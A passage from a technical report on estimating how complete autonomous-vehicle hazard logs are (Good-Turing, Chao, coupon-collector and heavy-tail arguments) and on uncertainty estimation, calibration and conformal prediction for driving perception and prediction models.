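where $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

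To see why the estimate $f_1/n$ works, suppose an engineer removes one event at random from a log of $n$ events and checks whether the rest include another of its kind. They don't if the removed event was the only example, which is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ events. The removed event therefore has a chance of $f_1/n$ of being new to the rest of the log. The next event on the road is in almost the same position, so it has about the same chance of being new.

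Suppose a fleet has logged 1,000 unusual events over a million kilometres, and 120 kinds of event occurred only once. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is about 12%. At one unusual event per 1,000 km, the fleet would at first encounter a new kind about every 8,300 km. If another 40 kinds occurred exactly twice, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 15% for that chance.

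The estimate requires no assumption about how heavy the tail is. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) calculates the estimate's worst-case mean-squared error for a given number of observations and kinds. But like the Poisson formula, Good-Turing estimation assumes that events are independent. If twelve cars from one fleet meet the same burst water main, the log will contain twelve sightings of that kind of hazard instead of one, which makes the log look more complete than it is.

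The 12% is also a total for all unseen kinds of event. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that the existing results on missing mass don't apply to individual unseen events. If an engineer names one kind in advance, such as a mattress falling off a truck, and none of the 1,000 unusual events was of that kind, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% for its share of unusual events. So the 12% is probably split among dozens of kinds or more.

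In 1984, Anne Chao published an estimator for the number of unseen kinds, which uses $f_2$, the number of kinds seen exactly twice:

$$\hat{f}_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

With 120 kinds seen once and 40 seen twice, the formula gives 180 unseen kinds. This estimate is a lower bound, apart from sampling error. It is accurate if all kinds are about equally frequent, but too low if some are much rarer than others. For example, a million kinds that each make up one in a trillion events would almost certainly not appear in a log of 1,000 events. Together they would add only one in a million to the missing mass, so they matter only if they are extremely dangerous.

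### Applying the formulas to a lidar study

*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) reports counts from real driving that can be used to try both formulas. To find out which conditions make a lidar system miss vehicles, experts first drew up a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which conditions affect which others, with probabilities learned from data. A statistical test then flagged 62 scenes in which the pattern of missed vehicles didn't fit the network, and the experts looked for the reason.

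They identified possible new triggering conditions in 33 of these scenes. The list contains ten kinds of condition and 90 occurrences. The most common kinds are traffic density and vehicle dimensions, with 20 occurrences each, and the least common are construction, with two, and a divider on the road, with one. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore 1/90, or about 1%, and Chao's formula gives half an unseen kind. By these estimates, the list is almost complete.

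There are good reasons to doubt this estimate. Some scenes contained several conditions, so the 90 occurrences aren't independent, and dividing by the 33 scenes instead gives 3%. In the other 29 flagged scenes, the experts could not name a new condition, and the formulas leave those scenes out, though Adee and colleagues accept that one may have been present. The data also contain 199,645 points from highways and only 863 from urban roads, so the estimate is of almost no use for cities. Adee and colleagues consider it hard to argue that such a list is complete, even after several rounds of additions.

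### The coupon-collector argument

Someone who collects football stickers might ask how many packets they need to buy before they have every player. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat types of driving scenario, such as a lane change or a cut-in, as the stickers. Their method has four steps:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate how often each occurs.
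2. Add an imaginary undiscovered type with probability $p_{\text{new}}$, and scale down the others to make room for it.
3. Simulate random draws to find the number $S$ needed to see every type at least once with a chosen probability $\tau$.
4. If the real database contains more than $S$ scenarios and none belongs to a new type, conclude with confidence $\tau$ that no type as common as $p_{\text{new}}$ is missing.

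If the imaginary type is much rarer than the others, $S$ is approximately $-\ln(1-\tau)/p_{\text{new}}$. This is the same calculation as the Poisson test distance, with scenarios in place of miles.

In one example, the database contains 50,000 highway scenarios of 45 types. To rule out a missing type with a probability of one in 10,000, at 99% confidence, the simulation requires 46,561 scenarios, so the database is large enough. To rule out one ten times rarer, it requires 512,982, so the engineers have to keep recording. (The formula gives about 460,500 for this case. Hauer and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

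The conclusion concerns the frequency of any single missing type, and may reveal little about the combined frequency of all missing types. Suppose there are 100,000 rare types, each with a probability of one in ten million per scenario. No missing type is then as common as one in 10,000, but the next scenario still has about a 1% chance of being a new type. Good-Turing estimation would give an estimate close to 1%, because a log of 50,000 scenarios would contain about 500 of these rare types, nearly all seen once.

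Hauer and colleagues tested four sets of frequencies, three of which were fictional. The fourth came from American driving data, but the researchers who analysed those data had defined six types by hand and assigned every recording to one of them, so they could not have discovered a seventh. Hauer and colleagues also warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of mountains.

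*Scenario coverage* can also refer to whether the scenarios in a database cover all relevant aspects of the operational design domain (ODD), as in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024). Checking this could reveal, for instance, that a database has no roundabouts in the rain. However, it can find gaps only in aspects of the ODD that somebody has thought to list.

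### Blind-spot mass

A kind of event that has occurred once is no longer unseen, but one example is rarely enough to train a system or measure how often it fails. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore generalizes the missing mass to the *blind-spot mass*, the total probability of all kinds of event seen fewer than $\tau$ times, where $\tau$ is now a number of examples. With $\tau = 1$, it equals the missing mass.

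Pal and colleagues used two datasets of motion recordings from wearable sensors, cut into 1,674 and 1,533 short windows, and the main diagnoses from 275 hospital admissions. None of the data come from driving. In the first wearable dataset and the hospital data, about 95% of the probability belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues conclude that such gaps are a general property of machine learning in use.

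The 95% figure depends heavily on how Pal and colleagues divided the data. When the 1,674 windows are sorted only by activity, such as walking or climbing stairs, they average 140 per activity. For 95% of the windows to belong to kinds with fewer than five examples, there must be about 400 kinds or more. Pal and colleagues created these kinds by subdividing the activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity. A different subdivision would have given a different figure, so the agreement between the two fields is weak evidence of a general law.

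The paper presents its method as Good-Turing estimation, but its published figures use each kind's observed share of the data as its probability. This gives unseen kinds a probability of zero, so the figures leave out the missing mass. In the log of 1,000 unusual events, using observed shares would give a blind-spot mass of 12% for kinds seen fewer than two times, all of it from the 120 kinds seen once. Good-Turing estimation gives 20%, made up of 12% for the unseen kinds and $2f_2/n$, or 8%, for those seen once.

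Pal and colleagues also divide a system's overall accuracy into its accuracy on well-represented kinds of events and its accuracy on the rest. For example, suppose 20% of events are of poorly represented kinds. If a vehicle mishandles 5% of those events and 0.1% of the others, the poorly represented kinds account for more than 90% of its failures. But engineers know least about the failure rate on poorly represented kinds, because they have so few examples from which to measure it.

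### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University has argued since at least 2018 that driving a vehicle and fixing each hazard as it appears, until no more appear, may never make the vehicle safe enough, however carefully engineers fix each problem.

Suppose one region has ten hazards, each of which a vehicle meets once per 10 million miles. Another has 100,000 hazards, each of which it meets once per 100 billion miles. In both regions the vehicle meets one hazard per million miles, so they look equally dangerous at first. If engineers fix every hazard as soon as a vehicle meets it, the expected rate of unfixed hazards after $n$ miles is

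$$\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i n}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is how often hazard $i$ occurs per mile. The share of the original rate that remains is then:

| Miles driven | Ten hazards | 100,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | Practically none | 99% |
| 10 billion | Practically none | 90% |
| 100 billion | Practically none | 37% |

After 100 million miles, engineers in the region with 100,000 hazards have fixed about 100 of them and made almost no difference. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) gives a similar example in which a billion miles of testing and fixing raises the average distance between dangerous surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

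*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) applies the argument to a hypothetical test programme with 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded road data and 10 million miles of road tests. A hazard that occurs once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the road data and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. Simulating 10 billion miles doesn't help if the simulation relies on road data that lack the hazard. Koopman and Wagner conclude that finding enough of the unknown hazards before release may be too expensive, so developers will also have to rely on monitoring after release.

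These calculations assume that the tail is heavy but don't show that it is. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his 2018 slides, and his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that such a distribution "could" defeat the approach.

Good-Turing estimation can help distinguish the two regions without 100 billion miles of driving. After 100 million miles, vehicles in either region have had about 100 encounters with hazards. In the region with ten hazards, each has occurred about ten times, and the estimated missing mass is close to zero. In the other, nearly all have occurred once, and the estimate is close to 100%. But engineers have to keep logging each hazard after fixing it. If they log only failures and every fix works, each hazard appears once in both regions' logs.

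The table also doesn't allow for fixes that may fail. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a March 2026 *Wired* article about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's vehicles to stop for school buses. He speculates that bad behaviour may be harder to correct in end-to-end models.

### How sorting, severity and change affect the estimates

Counting kinds of events requires a rule for deciding when two events are the same kind. One engineer might sort the 1,000 unusual events into 20 broad kinds, such as "object on the road" and "road closed". Each kind would probably have occurred several times, so the estimated missing mass would be zero. Another engineer might separate the events by object, weather and light, find that 600 of them are unique, and estimate a missing mass of 60%. Finer sorting can never lower the estimate, which reaches 100% if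 the engineer records so much detail that no two events are alike.

A useful division would group events that the driving system handles in the same way, so that testing one tells engineers about the rest. But this grouping depends on the software, and engineers may not discover that it is wrong until the system fails. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the vehicle should stop and then drive on when the way is clear. If a road worker is holding up the sign, the vehicle has to wait until they turn it around. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, so a catalogue sorted by object that already included all three would not count either scene as new.

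Missing mass also measures how often new kinds of event occur, not how much harm they do. Suppose 12% of one fleet's unusual events are new, and one in 10,000 of these injures someone. In another fleet, only 1% are new, but one in 100 of them injures someone. New events then cause about eight times as many injuries per unusual event in the second fleet, even though its log looks far more complete. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each kind of event by its consequences, using weights they call illustrative. This can work for kinds with a few examples, but nobody can assign a weight to a kind they haven't thought of.

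Engineers could instead count only events that ended in hard braking or a near miss. The missing mass would then be more closely related to danger, but they would have fewer events to count. The log would also leave out any hazard that the vehicle passed without detecting.

Like a crash rate, the missing mass applies to future driving only if the roads and traffic stay the same. An estimate of 0.1% from a log recorded before electric scooters appeared could have been correct for the traffic of that time, but it would not have accounted for the scooters.

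### Whether a vehicle has to meet each hazard first

The heavy-tail argument assumes that a vehicle fails at every hazard until engineers fix its response to that specific hazard. Critics can reply that a vehicle can handle many hazards without a specific fix. For example, a vehicle that stops for anything solid in its path can avoid a mattress even if it has never encountered one and cannot identify it. If this kind of general competence handles 99% of new hazards, a vehicle in the region with 100,000 hazards fails once per 100 million miles instead of once per million, before engineers make any specific fixes. General competence greatly lowers the failure probability $p_s$ but leaves the tail just as heavy.

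Human drivers can drive fairly safely without having met every hazard before, since the American death rate is only about one per 100 million miles. Koopman accepts that people usually cope with situations that are new to them. He describes slowing down when he saw a dog standing oddly in the middle of the road with a person at the roadside. He guessed correctly that the dog was straining against a leash he couldn't see, and that driving between them would have caught it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) accepts that technical solutions to a heavy tail may exist, but adds that substantial risk may remain after release.

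Waymo's record is some evidence of general competence in automated vehicles. If its fleet had met one new hazard per million miles, it would have met about 271 by June 2026, yet it had about three serious crashes from all causes. But nobody outside the company knows how many new hazards it met. Koopman also argues that today's robotaxis are hybrids of computer and human, because remote assistants help when the software's confidence is low. Their record therefore doesn't show what the software could handle alone.

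It is also uncertain whether systems can acquire such competence from driving data. Mobileye's *why learning from data gets harder in the tail* argues that heavy-tailed data can make errors fall very slowly as the amount of data grows. If the error falls with the 0.1 power of the amount of data, reducing it a hundredfold takes $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, times as much data. The argument depends on this exponent, which Mobileye supports with a theoretical construction. The company also sells driving technology, so it has an interest in which approach developers choose.

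Researchers could test this directly by removing whole categories from the training data, such as all animals or all trailers, and measuring how often the system fails when it meets them. If it fails hardly more often than a system trained on everything, it doesn't need to see each hazard in training. If it fails many times more often, the heavy-tail argument applies almost fully. Researchers can only remove categories they can name, so the test may still underestimate how often a system would fail in stranger situations.

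Developers could also record how their vehicles handle each new kind of event the first time, with and without remote help. Suppose the vehicles safely handled all 120 kinds of event seen only once in the log, without help. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the chance of mishandling such an event is 2.5%. Multiplying this limit by a missing mass of 12% gives a chance of at most about 0.3% that the next unusual event is both new and mishandled. At one unusual event per 1,000 km, that still allows one such failure every 330,000 km, so a fleet would need a far longer log to show that its general competence is good enough.

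## Measuring the uncertainty of perception and prediction models

Driving logs can help engineers estimate how often a fleet will encounter something new. Each vehicle must also detect these cases on the road, which requires estimating in real time how reliable its perception and prediction are. Neural networks already give each classification a confidence score, such as "pedestrian, 97%", but the score can be high even for an object unlike anything in the training data, so it is not a reliable estimate of the probability that the classification is correct.

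### Why a high probability is not evidence of knowledge

A typical classifier calculates a raw score $z_k$ for each class it has learned. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class probabilities from a softmax classifier always sum to one. A network trained only on cars, pedestrians and cyclists must therefore divide all of the probability among those three classes, even when the object is a deer. If its raw scores for the deer are 6, 2 and 1, it outputs "car" with a probability of 97.6%. The probability is high because "car" fits much better than the other two classes, even if it fits badly.

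Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Subtracting 10 from scores of 6, 2 and 1 gives −4, −8 and −9, but the top class's probability is still 97.6%. The output therefore doesn't show when every class scored low, which might have been a sign that the object was unfamiliar.

Some detectors, including the widely used YOLOv8, score each class separately, so the probabilities don't have to sum to one. If the raw score for "car" were −4, such a detector would give "car" a probability of 1.8% and the other classes even less. That avoids a confident mistake, but detectors normally discard boxes with such low scores as background, so the planner might never receive a detection of the deer.

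### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately on the same data, each from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of the networks' probabilities. The networks should give similar answers on familiar inputs because the training data constrain them, but they may disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$. It is zero bits when one outcome is certain and one bit when two outcomes are equally likely. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review of uncertainty methods for driving perception, gives the usual decomposition. For $M$ members with predictions $p_1$ to $p_M$, it is

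$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\right) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m) + I$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the *expected entropy*, is the average uncertainty of the members' individual predictions and estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder $I$, the *mutual information*, measures how much those predictions differ and estimates epistemic uncertainty.

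Suppose two ensembles of four networks estimate the chance that a cyclist will turn left:

| | Members' predictions | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Ensemble B | 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

The average is 50% in both cases, so a planner that receives only the average can't distinguish them. In ensemble A, every member gives the turn a probability of about 50%, as might happen at a junction where half of all cyclists turn. In ensemble B, some members give a probability near 0% and others near 100%, which suggests that the training data were insufficient to determine which prediction is right.

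For predicted positions, if each network in an ensemble outputs a normal distribution, the total variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026). Suppose three networks predict that a pedestrian will be 3, 4 and 5 m away in two seconds, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The average variance is 0.25 m², which is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is 0.67 m², which is the epistemic part. The overall standard deviation is 0.96 m.

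Variance measures spread around an average, which can mislead when there are several distinct possibilities. At a T-junction, the average of "left" and "right" is a path straight into the building opposite. *Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2024) therefore fits a mixture of bell curves to each network's predicted end positions. It estimates the entropies from samples of these mixtures because no exact formula exists.

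### Other methods, their costs and their assumptions

**Predicted variances** are the cheapest option. The network outputs a position $f$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and the training loss for a true position $y$ is

$$\frac{(y-f)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

A larger variance makes the first term smaller and the second larger, and their sum is smallest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error. If the network's position errors are typically 0.5 m by day and 2 m at dusk, it learns to output standard deviations close to those values. This method takes almost no extra computing, but it estimates only aleatoric uncertainty. If the training data contained no fog, the network has not learned how large its errors are in fog.

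**Monte Carlo dropout** imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training. Engineers leave it on when the car is driving and run each image through the network several times, so each pass uses a slightly different network. The spread of the outputs is the uncertainty estimate. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this method can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference over the weights. The approximation is rough, and the spread depends on the dropout rate the engineers choose.

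**Evidential networks** output an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes instead of a probability. With $S = \sum_k (e_k + 1)$, the probability of a class is $(e_k+1)/S$ and the uncertainty is $u = K/S$. For three classes, evidence of (0, 0, 0) and (9, 9, 9) both give probabilities of one third, but the uncertainty is 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The method needs only one forward pass. It relies on the network outputting little evidence for unfamiliar images, although ordinary training contains no such images. The usual loss also keeps falling as the evidence for the correct class grows, even after the network classifies the image correctly. According to *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (2024), this leads to overconfidence.

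**Distance-aware methods** estimate uncertainty from an input's distance to the training data in the network's internal representation. Schmidt and colleagues use this distance to identify corner cases. One version, deterministic uncertainty quantification, keeps a central point for each class and measures the distance to the nearest one. But a network that separates pedestrians from cars by their outline may discard the features that distinguish a deer from a pedestrian, and so place the deer close to the pedestrians.

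**Last-layer Bayesian methods** treat only the final layer's weights as uncertain. If $\phi$ is the vector of features entering that layer and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of its weights, the variance of the output is $\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi$. This variance is small for combinations of features that were common in training and large for rare ones. The method needs little more computation than a normal forward pass, but it assumes the earlier layers are correct, so it has the same weakness with the deer.

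The bird's-eye-view study compared costs for a network that turns camera images into a map of nearby vehicles:

| Method | Training time | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 10 hours | 54 ms |
| Ensemble of three | 30 hours | 147 ms |
| Dropout, ten passes | 10 hours | 457 ms |
| Evidential network | 10 hours | 55 ms |

At 100 km/h, a car travels 1.5 m in 54 ms and almost 13 m in 457 ms. Engineers can shorten the delay by sharing most of the network and duplicating only the last part, or by running the passes in parallel.

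### Calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: of predictions made at 80%, 80% should be right. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Engineers sort $N$ test predictions into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

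where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Because of the absolute value, the ECE doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

The simplest correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides every raw score by a number $T$ before the softmax. Engineers choose the $T$ that works best on held-out data. With $T = 2$, the deer's scores become 3, 1 and 0.5, and the probability of "car" falls from 97.6% to 82%. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the accuracy doesn't change. But the same $T$ applies to every class and every kind of weather.

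A low ECE can hide a badly calibrated rare class. Suppose a detector makes 100,000 detections, all at 95% confidence. It is right 95% of the time for the 99,500 cars and pedestrians, but only 60% of the time for the 500 wheelchair users. Overall accuracy is 94.8%, so the ECE is under 0.2 percentage points, even though the detector is overconfident by 35 points for wheelchair users. Temperature scaling would change almost nothing, because average confidence already nearly matches overall accuracy.

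Measuring calibration separately for each class exposes the problem if each class has enough examples. If a test set has 20 wheelchair users and the model detects 12 of them, the 95% interval for its accuracy on that class runs from 36% to 81%. An open-class event has no examples, so its calibration can't be measured at all.

Common and easy cases dominate real test sets too. In the bird's-eye-view study, one three-network ensemble had an ECE of 0.6% for vehicles, but the intersection over union between the area it marked as vehicle and the true vehicle area was only 36%. Most of the map contains no vehicle, and the ensemble predicts those empty parts correctly with high confidence.

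### Fog, rain and unfamiliar cameras

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested many of these methods on images and other non-driving data, which they made progressively less like the training data. Calibration generally got worse as the difference grew. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but poorly on shifted data, where deep ensembles usually performed best.

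*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for object detection. The networks were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and tested on similar images with and without simulated fog that cut visibility to 150 m. In fog, the single network's calibration error rose from 11.8% to 17.1%. With dropout it rose from 10.9% to 14.6%, and with an ensemble of five networks from 9.8% to 12.1%. The ensemble was therefore about as well calibrated in fog as the single network was in clear weather. However, it was only slightly more accurate than the single network at detecting objects in fog. Its average precision, a standard accuracy score, fell from 38.8 to 26.4, while the single network's fell from 37.8 to 26.1.

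Boxes from different detectors in an ensemble must be matched before they can be compared. Yang and colleagues group overlapping boxes of the same class, take the highest confidence in each group and multiply it by the share of detectors that found the object. If two of five detectors find an object and the higher confidence is 90%, the combined confidence is 36%. If none of them finds an object, the method produces no box and therefore no uncertainty estimate for it.

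Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, reached a less favourable result for ensembles. Their network assigns a class to every pixel and builds on SAM2, a large pretrained vision model. They trained it on clear Cityscapes images and tested it with simulated rain and fog:

| Method | ECE, clear | ECE, rain | ECE, fog | Time per image |
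|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.95% | 5.09% | 3.09% | 59 ms |
| Ten decoders, one shared encoder | 0.65% | 7.07% | 4.82% | 315 ms |
| Dropout, ten passes | 1.30% | 5.33% | 5.67% | 656 ms |
| Flipped and rescaled copies of the image | 1.76% | 0.84% | 7.46% | 203 ms |
| Evidential network | 4.97% | 12.24% | 14.26% | 73 ms |

The ensemble of decoders was the best calibrated in clear weather but worse than the single network in rain and fog. Averaging over altered copies of the image was best in rain and second worst in fog. A developer who chose a method based on its results in clear weather or rain could choose badly for fog.

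The ensemble's uncertainty located errors better than the single network's. In clear weather, the ensemble marked 92% of wrongly classified pixels as uncertain, compared with 76% for the single network. But Landgraf and colleagues set the threshold at each image's median uncertainty, so half of all pixels counted as uncertain, which is too many to use as a signal to brake.

The evidential network did worst on every measure in the driving tests, but Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues (2026) report a conflicting result in *Ev-YOLO*. They built an evidential version of YOLOv8, trained it on KITTI, a dataset recorded in Germany, and tested it without retraining on MUSES, which contains bad weather and night scenes, and nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore. The ordinary detector's ECE rose from 3.4% on KITTI to 15.4% and 18.8% on the other two, while the evidential version's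 ECE stayed at or below 0.5%.

That doesn't solve the problem, because both detectors scored only 6 or 7 for accuracy on MUSES and about 17 on nuScenes. On the same scale, the ordinary detector scored 91 on KITTI and the evidential one scored 86. A detector can be well calibrated and still useless. If it gives every box a confidence of 6%, and 6% of the boxes are right, its ECE is zero even though its confidence scores don't distinguish real objects from false detections. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues warn that a mild tendency to underconfidence lowers their ECE, and they treat ECE only as supporting evidence.

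The stronger result concerns the position of the boxes. On MUSES, a wrong box had a 98% chance of having higher uncertainty than a correct one, compared with 83% for the ordinary detector. This could help a planner discount bad boxes, but it doesn't cover objects the detector missed.

These tests don't isolate the causes. MUSES mixes darkness with rain, fog and snow, and nuScenes differs from KITTI in its cameras as well as its cities. Simulated fog isolates the effect on the image, but real fog also leaves drops on the lens and makes people drive differently.

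### Prediction in unfamiliar traffic

A new manoeuvre may affect movement prediction more than a new city does. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) used nuScenes to test a simple predictor that assumes every vehicle keeps its current velocity. Ninety percent of the predictor's errors were below 23.9 m in one city and 23.7 m in the other. But a margin wide enough for 90% of vehicles driving straight contained only 67% of turning vehicles. (The next section discusses such margins.) A learned predictor that uses maps could be more sensitive to a change of city. For pedestrians, *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that the predicted spread was generally less accurate on a dataset left out of training.

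In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), Filos, Tigkas and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks to imitate expert drivers and measured how much the networks' estimates of a planned path's likelihood differed. They took large differences as a sign of an unfamiliar scene.

Distelzweig and colleagues compared that measure with their own entropy method on nuScenes, using ensembles of three models. Epistemic uncertainty had a correlation with prediction error of 0.04 to 0.17 under the older measure and 0.21 to 0.28 under theirs. Total uncertainty correlated better with error, reaching 0.39 for deep ensembles, 0.37 for dropout and 0.27 for single networks. Even a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in error, so the uncertainty estimate gives no clear warning of most large errors.

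They also made scenes unfamiliar, for example by shuffling a vehicle's past positions or deleting three-quarters of the lanes. In most cases, the correlation with error fell. Epistemic uncertainty rose, and its median in the altered scenes was usually above the upper quartile for ordinary ones. An alarm set at that quartile would catch more than half the altered scenes but also go off in a quarter of the ordinary ones. Blanking out half the recorded history, the change most like a sensor failure, was harder to detect.

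### Uncertainty inside end-to-end models

Many end-to-end models still produce an internal map and tracks of nearby vehicles, and engineers can attach an uncertainty to both. *UniUncer* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a bell curve, for each point on a lane line or vehicle outline. The planner receives the spreads along with the positions, and adjusts how much it relies on past frames according to how uncertain the present ones are. This slows the system by only about half a frame per second.

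On nuScenes, the average distance between the planned and recorded paths fell from 0.61 to 0.57 m. An earlier method that modelled only the map's uncertainty had reached 0.60 m, so most of the gain seems to require modelling the vehicles' uncertainty too. On a harder benchmark, NavsimV2, the overall driving score rose from 25.9 to 28.7. The score fell slightly on the original scenes but rose on synthetic ones, whose visual flaws can confuse perception. These results are good evidence that the spreads help the planner with noisy inputs, but they don't show whether the spreads help with open-class events, because the spreads represent aleatoric uncertainty.

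*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) draws 128 candidate paths from a diffusion model for each moment. A simple safety rule based on these paths raised a simulated driving score by 1.7%. Despite the word "ensemble", the paths all come from one planner, so if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one, all 128 may lead into the closed lane. A true ensemble of planners could reveal more, but *Mimir* (2025), a paper on another end-to-end planner, points out that training several models makes deployment much more expensive.

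### When every member is wrong in the same way

Ensembles measure epistemic uncertainty by how much their networks disagree, so they can miss it when all the networks make the same mistake. This can happen because the networks usually learn from the same data. If those data contain no electric scooters, five networks may all classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian with 97% confidence. The mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, is then zero, and the total uncertainty is only 0.2 bits.

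Disagreement among ensemble members or dropout samples did not help detect unknown objects in the bird's-eye-view study, which left one class out of training (motorcycles in nuScenes, deer in a simulator) and checked whether its pixels had higher epistemic uncertainty than familiar ones. Across two network designs and two training losses, ensembles had an AUC of 0.39 to 0.54 and dropout 0.32 to 0.44, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Disagreement was often lower on the unknown objects, likely because members disagree most about the exact edges of familiar vehicles and agree that the unfamiliar object is background. The entropy of a single network's predictions did better, with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.81.

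Better training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the true probability of an outcome is either very low or very high, say 1% or 99%, and the data don't determine which. An ideal ensemble would look like ensemble B in the table above, with half of its members at each value and 0.92 bits of mutual information. But a prediction of 50% minimises the training loss, so every member converges on it as training improves, which produces ensemble A. The true probability is still unknown, but the decomposition now attributes all of the uncertainty to chance.

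The same mislabelling can occur when the networks are too inflexible to fit the true function. *Position* (2025), a paper on what epistemic estimates leave out, gives an example with almost no noise in the data. The members of a deep ensemble shared a systematic error, and the ensemble overestimated aleatoric uncertainty while its epistemic estimate stayed low. An engineer who trusted these estimates would conclude that more data could not help.

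It is unclear how common this is in driving models. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensemble members with different weights computed nearly the same function, even on shifted data where errors grew. Some trajectory predictors use graph networks, but the study did not test them. Distelzweig and colleagues did see disagreement rise in their altered scenes. However, the shuffled positions in those scenes are physically impossible, which may make them easier to detect than a scooter rider, who looks much like a pedestrian.

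*Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (2019) points out that five networks in an ensemble can agree by chance far from the training data, and that adding more makes this less likely. But adding networks doesn't remove an error they all share. Averaging their predictions can even hide disagreement. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that the differences between ensembles vanish as each ensemble grows.

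Engineers can also reward an ensemble's members during training for making different predictions. According to *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), this harms ensembles of large networks, because most of their members' predictions are confident and correct, and forcing them to differ makes some of them wrong.

Combining different network designs looks more promising. In Distelzweig and colleagues' tests, an ensemble of three different predictors gave more useful uncertainty estimates than a single network in every altered scene. Only one of the ensembles built from a single design also did so in every scene. Different designs make different mistakes when the data are consistent with several answers. Combining designs is less likely to help with the scooter, because the three predictors learned from the same recordings.

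## Prediction sets with coverage guarantees

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's predictions into sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate. For a pedestrian's future position, the set is a region of the road, and for an object's class, it is a list of possible labels. The method sizes these sets using the model's errors on recorded cases rather than the uncertainty the model reports, so it also works for an ensemble whose members all make the same mistake. But the guarantee is an average over cases like the recorded ones, so it is weakest for rare events and events of unknown types.

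### Drawing a region around a pedestrian

The most common version is *split conformal prediction*. Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and engineers want a region that contains the true position 95% of the time. The permitted miss rate $\alpha$ is then 5%.

1. Set aside $n$ recorded cases that the network did not train on, for example 200.
2. For each case, measure the distance between the predicted and the true position.
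3. Sort these errors and take the one of rank $k = (n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Here $201 \times 0.95 = 190.95$, so $k = 191$.
4. If the 191st smallest error is 1.4 m, draw a circle with a radius of 1.4 m around every new predicted position.

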